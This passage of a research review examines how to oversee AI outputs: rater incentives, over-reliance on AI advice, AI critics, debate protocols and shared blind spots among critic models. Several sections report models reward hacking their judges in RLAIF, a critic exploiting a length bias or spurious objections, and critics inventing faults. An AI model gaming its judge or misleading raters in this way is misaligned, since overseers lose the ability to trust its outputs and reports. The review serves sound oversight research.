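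The two studies by Recchia and colleagues also give little support to bonuses, but neither was a good test. In the first, half the participants knew about a £6 bonus, and it made no difference to their accuracy. However, the bonus depended on whether an AI model that imitated their way of questioning the chatbot became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, not on whether their own answers were correct, and nobody earned it. In the second study, the 39 people in the second wave earned $15 for each correct answer, on top of their flat fee. Those without a checklist were right 74% of the time, the same as in the first wave, and online research still made people more confident in wrong AI answers. But the researchers had not assigned people to the two waves at random, and they had changed the instructions as well as the pay.

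Bonuses had a clearer effect in experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered questions rather than rating outputs, but they had to decide whether to trust an AI answer. The researchers chose questions about small visual details in films because the AI system almost always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and they could decline to answer at no cost.

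Among people with AI advice, these payments raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the third. People who could choose whether to see the advice also asked for it less often. But in the first two experiments, people without AI got about 28% right even when they weren't paid for accuracy. In the first, people with both AI advice and payments declined only 2% of the questions and lost an average of about six cents per question, although they would have lost nothing if they had declined them all.

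Since the advice was wrong by design, these experiments can't show whether the payments also made people reject good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave in which the AI was sometimes right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives didn't eliminate the problem.

### Why an accuracy bonus may not be enough

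Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a partial explanation. Suppose someone earns γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working out the answer alone takes effort worth λ. If the person is right with probability P_H and the AI with probability P_AI, then a person who cares only about money will accept the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

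Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and puts the effort at 2 cents. The last term is then 0.2. A rater who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept the advice of an AI that is right only 60% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the work. Doubling the pay to 20 cents halves the gap, so the rater accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is right at least 70% of the time.

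An employer can also pay an extra bonus for right answers that raters work out themselves. In the first example, a bonus of 2.5 cents would close the gap, because a rater who is right 80% of the time would earn an average of 2 cents from it, which equals the value of the effort.

Holstein and colleagues tested incentives on 180 people who identified objects in distorted images with the help of an AI system. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI was unsure of its answer. The maximum earnings were the same in all three groups. The third group's bonus reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved accuracy. The second group's bonus led people to solve images themselves even when this made them less accurate, presumably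 because it also paid them to ignore the AI on images where the AI was better than they were.

The formula assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. They may overestimate it, and higher pay for accuracy does little to correct that. A rater who wrongly believes the AI is right 90% of the time, and expects to be right 80% of the time without it, will accept its answer at any rate of pay. In one of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people had access to AI advice, but they gave far fewer right answers.

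The targeted bonus avoids some of this difficulty, because it shows raters when their own work is most likely to be needed. An employer could try it on fact-checking with an AI rater like the one at Google DeepMind, whose confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well. Jain and colleagues offered the same bonus for a correct rating whether the rater had worked it out or copied it from the AI.

### Warnings, training and practice

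None of these studies tested warnings directly by comparing raters who received one with raters who didn't. But they do show that general warnings don't prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues told every assisted rater that the AI could make mistakes, and repeated the warning beside its output. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still made errors by following it. Dong and colleagues told their experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but the experts still let more than half of the planted errors pass.

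A warning on every answer, like a devil's advocate who objects to every proposal, doesn't help raters decide which answers are wrong. A more specific warning could work better, as the instruction to look for security flaws did with software engineers. Telling raters to check whether an answer's quotations are real might help similarly, and a developer could test this by giving the instruction to a random half of its raters.

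These studies don't directly test rater training either. Jain and colleagues gave everyone a short tutorial and a quiz. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues taught everyone ways of cross-examining a chatbot, such as asking about each possible answer in a separate conversation. Participants still did worse than the chatbot alone, but there was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the lesson helped. The session that taught intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated images did make them better at telling these from real ones, but that is a very different task from checking a factual claim.

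Practice may have helped raters more than any of the measures Jain and colleagues deliberately tested. In a final round of experiments with the same pool of raters, single unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly more than the gain from showing new raters the quotations. The researchers did not assign practice at random, so some of this improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Some raters had also done similar work for other teams at the company.

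The practised raters no longer benefited from the quotations. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An employer who tested an assistant only on new raters could therefore keep using it after it had started to make them less accurate.

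## Can AI critics and debaters serve as adversarial reviewers?

Raters miss errors partly because they lack the time or knowledge to find them. An AI system may have both, so developers have tried two main ways of using one model to argue against another's answers.

One approach uses a critic model. After another model answers a question or writes a program, the critic receives the task and the answer and lists the faults it finds. A human rater then reads the answer alongside the list and decides whether the answer is good enough. Some reported faults will be wrong, so the rater's job is now mostly to check which ones are real.

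The other is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. In training, the winner gets the reward. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Suppose the question is who stole a ring in a long story that the judge hasn't read. One debater blames the butler, and the other quotes the line in which the cook confesses. The judge has no time to find that line but can easily understand it.

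### Early experiments

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested AI critics on code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them, and the team used these examples and human ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task.

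The test favoured CriticGPT because it had trained on inserted bugs, but ChatGPT without that training also caught many more bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and gaps in their knowledge, so expert programmers might have done better. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so people can filter out some of a critic's false alarms.

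The first debate experiments with human judges used questions about long stories that the judges could not read in full. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write debates of one or two turns, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) tried longer debates between skilled human debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that is right in half the cases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. But when Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

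In all these experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Much of the early gain probably came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, which a good search tool might also do.

### What to compare debate with

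Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers, and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time without help and accepts the adviser's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. The judge is then right 50% of the time with consultancy. If the judge is right 65% of the time with debate, debate beats consultancy by 15 percentage points but improves on the unaided judge by only 5.

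| Help for the judge | How often the adviser is right | How often the judge is right | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | +5 points |
| Adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer | 50% | 50% | +15 points |
| Adviser argues for the answer it believes | 80% | 68% | −3 points |

An experimenter who used only the second row would report a large benefit, though most of it comes from the harm the adviser did. This harm occurs in real experiments. Recchia and colleagues note that in Khan's study, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in Michael's study, the consultant caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

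The fair comparison for debate depends on which risk concerns the developer. Raters today mostly see answers from models that were not told to deceive, so the realistic alternative to debate is an adviser that argues for the answer it judges correct, which researchers call open consultancy. An adviser that is assigned an answer better represents a future model that deliberately argues for false answers.

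*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues against ranking debate and consultancy by the judge's accuracy, because how much a model gains by telling the truth matters more for training. In its example, the judge accepts the adviser's answer 80% of the time, whichever answer the adviser defends, so training the adviser on the judge's approval doesn't reward honesty.

### People who judge AI debates

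Two recent studies asked people for an answer before and after they read an AI debate, which measures the debate's effect without relying on consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the second study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. They had far more knowledge of the subject than the judges did, but no hidden text to quote from.

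| Subject and help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues report a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy, but judges who read a debate improved by only seven points. The rest of the gap arises because consultancy slightly lowered judges' accuracy and because the groups differed in starting accuracy.

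The 16-point gain in the study by Carro and colleagues is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect. The group that read debates happened to start well below 50% accuracy, and people who changed their answers at random would have moved towards 50% anyway. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right at the end, a score that guessing could easily produce.

The study's other groups allow a better estimate, because two of them also read a debate and gave a new answer before discussing it with others. Among the roughly 324 people who did this across the study, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% (rough 95% confidence interval for the final figure: 53% to 64%). Debate therefore does seem to help, by about ten points, but people were still wrong about two times in five.

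It is less clear that the disagreement caused the gain. Nobody in the study read a neutral summary of the subject, and people who know nothing about supersonic aircraft may improve after reading any text that contains the facts. Carro and colleagues also tested some people on a different question about the same subject, to see whether the correction carried over. They got 58% right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

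Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Among judges who read a debate alone or before talking to others, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. An employer could keep only the confident verdicts, but that would discard a lot of work. A cutoff of 85% confidence left only 28% of verdicts, and 75% of those were right.

People who read a debate did not become more accurate by discussing it in small groups. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

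### When the judge can see everything

A rater checking a program can usually see both the program and the task, so nothing is hidden from them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly under these conditions. Elasky and colleagues later looked for when an opponent does help.

In their experiments, a stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own solution. In debate, a critic also read the solution and either endorsed or disputed it. No model had to argue against its own assessment, so consultancy was a fair comparison for debate. The score in the last column below averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

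| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 points |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 points |

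(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

In the three pairings with a large gain, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic therefore helped judges tell right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Wrongly approving an answer also does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting one.

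Of the five pairings, the critic helped only in the three where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Once the judges in those two pairings had a critic's opinion, they also checked the solution themselves much less often and relied on the opinion instead, much like a nurse who confirms a colleague's dose without recalculating it. Either difference could explain why the critic didn't help, but their effects can't be separated because both occurred in the same two pairings. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

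Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judge. A developer checking finished answers could therefore probably skip the debate and use one good critique.

These judges were all AI systems, and other AI judges have responded less well. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same debates as their human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. One reason may be that one debater always had to defend the false answer, and a judge who already knows the right answer gains little from a skilled argument against it. The critic in the other study could agree with a correct answer.

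### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can keep a model from learning to produce errors that its judge misses. They trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also acted as a critic, attacking the solution and receiving a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

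Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising even as the share of correct solutions eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Preventing the collapse in accuracy is the more useful benefit, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

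The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model's accuracy rose but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge benefits from any objection the judge accepts, whether or not it is valid. Human raters are also swayed by length, so they would probably need similar protection.

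### Invented faults

Critics raise false alarms without any such incentive. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers that received only the text of papers and still made confident, specific criticisms of the figures.

AI reviewers' complaints are more often false when they concern mathematics. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran AI reviewers on clean copies of papers, only 3% of the leading systems' general complaints were clearly false. But 30% of their complaints about the mathematics were false in astrophysics papers, and 67% in machine-learning papers. These false complaints about mathematics made up half of all the false complaints.

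A complaint about a derivation is among the hardest for a rater to check without expertise. A rater who can't follow the mathematics and trusts the critic will reject sound work when the critic is wrong. An employer could send these complaints to a specialist and leave the rest to ordinary raters.

### Where AI reviewers stand now

The best AI reviewers are fairly good at finding planted errors. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers. The medical journals' reviewers caught a much lower share, but the errors were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that other existing AI review systems struggled to find contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. Human raters found that a third of these insertions didn't fit the surrounding text, which should have made them easier to spot.

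AI reviewers also find errors that experts missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist noted that only one reviewer, an AI, questioned a paper that described a device as both unprotected and sealed in a coating. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the problems and official solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The model found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed and had not seen anyone else point out.

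In the most impressive case, an AI model led experts to find errors in their own work by accident. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. Its score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle mistakes, and each corrected solution matched the model's.

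The model solved the problems independently, without being asked to review anything, and the differences between its answers and the experts' showed the experts where to look for errors. This makes it closer to a second checker than to a critic. The method misses any error that the model and the experts share, because their answers then match. That could happen here, since some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. The method also works only for problems with one definite answer.

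AI systems do much worse when quality is a matter of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used 92 questions, each offering two AI safety research proposals, to test whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few questions, its score is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, also scored near chance, so general ability doesn't seem to help much.

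The comparison somewhat favors the humans. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, while the models had no such discussion. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence, and to 77% once the team kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

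A model can also disagree with experts and be right, and choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from finding a fault in one. But many rating tasks involve choosing the better of two answers, so the result is a reason to doubt an AI critic's opinion on open-ended rating tasks. It doesn't mean that models are poor at research in general, because in *TasteVal* (2026), Sherburn found that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts on problems where the results could be measured.

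### Does an AI opponent do better than an assigned human?

A human devil's advocate has to object to everything and may know no more than the rest of the group. An AI debater with an assigned side also has to argue it whether or not the answer is right, so its opposition is not evidence of an error. The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues was free to agree. It objected more often when the solution was wrong, which made its objections informative.

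An AI system can overcome the second problem more easily, because it can supply evidence that the judge doesn't have. A critic of a program can supply an input that makes the program fail. The rater can then run the program on that input, whether the critic was sincere, playing a role or trying to win a reward. The experiments on hidden stories fit this explanation, since debate helped most when debaters could quote something the judge had not read. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study fits it too, since relevant quotations helped raters and the AI's verdicts misled them.

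A critic without such evidence is of little help. In the pairings where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, it didn't help, and the judge checked less. When the rater can't verify a claim, as with many historical or medical questions, the outcome depends on how much the rater trusts the critic.

Nemeth's experiments suggest that people discount a human who plays a role. With AI, the danger may instead be that people are too easily persuaded. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 fell from 66% to 53% when an AI consultant argued against those beliefs. An opposing argument limits this damage, as it seemed to when Recchia and colleagues showed people the case for both answers. None of these studies tests whether people respond differently to an AI critic that chose its side and one that was assigned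 a side. Experimenters could test this by giving two groups the same critique but describing it differently to each, as Nemeth did.

### Do critics share the model's blind spots?

Developers often use a copy of the model as its critic. This costs little, but the copy may have learned the same falsehoods and lack the same information as the original, in which case it will miss the same errors.

A copy of the model that wrote the work can still be a useful critic. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model wrote the solutions and criticised them, which was enough to keep the judge accurate. A model can make a slip in a long calculation and catch it on a second reading. A copy is least likely to help when the mistake comes from something false the model has learned, because the copy has learned it too and will accept the mistake.

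Different models share some mistakes too. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* required the areas of certain surfaces. Without web access, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all calculated lengths instead. With access, Gemini and GLM both used formulas for five dimensions on a four-dimensional problem. Three reviewers from three companies would count as independent by most standards, but a majority vote among these three would have confirmed the wrong answer.

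In other tests, several systems together find many more errors than one system alone. In Litvak's study, the best system missed 29 errors, and the others together found 22 of them. The remaining seven, all deletions, may reflect a weakness the systems share, or may have been the hardest errors to find.

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of similar and different reviewers. They formed panels of AI judges, told some to hold a false belief about the subject, and had each panel discuss a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% during the discussion, which could be chance. In panels of seven that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one in the panels of copies, but gave up a wrong answer more than twice as often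 as a right one in the mixed panels.

The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the different models may not explain the whole improvement. Going from three to seven judges made no significant difference for either kind of panel. A developer who can afford several critics should therefore probably use different models before adding more copies of one.

Training a model against a critic can increase the share of its errors that the critic misses. Suppose a model's answers contain 20 errors, and the critic can't detect 10 of them because it would make the same mistakes. It catches 70% of the other 10, which is 35% of the total. The developer then trains the model against the critic until only one detectable error remains. The critic now catches an average of 0.7 of the 11 remaining errors, or about 6%. Tests with planted errors of the detectable kind wouldn't reveal this drop,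 because the critic would still catch 70% of them.
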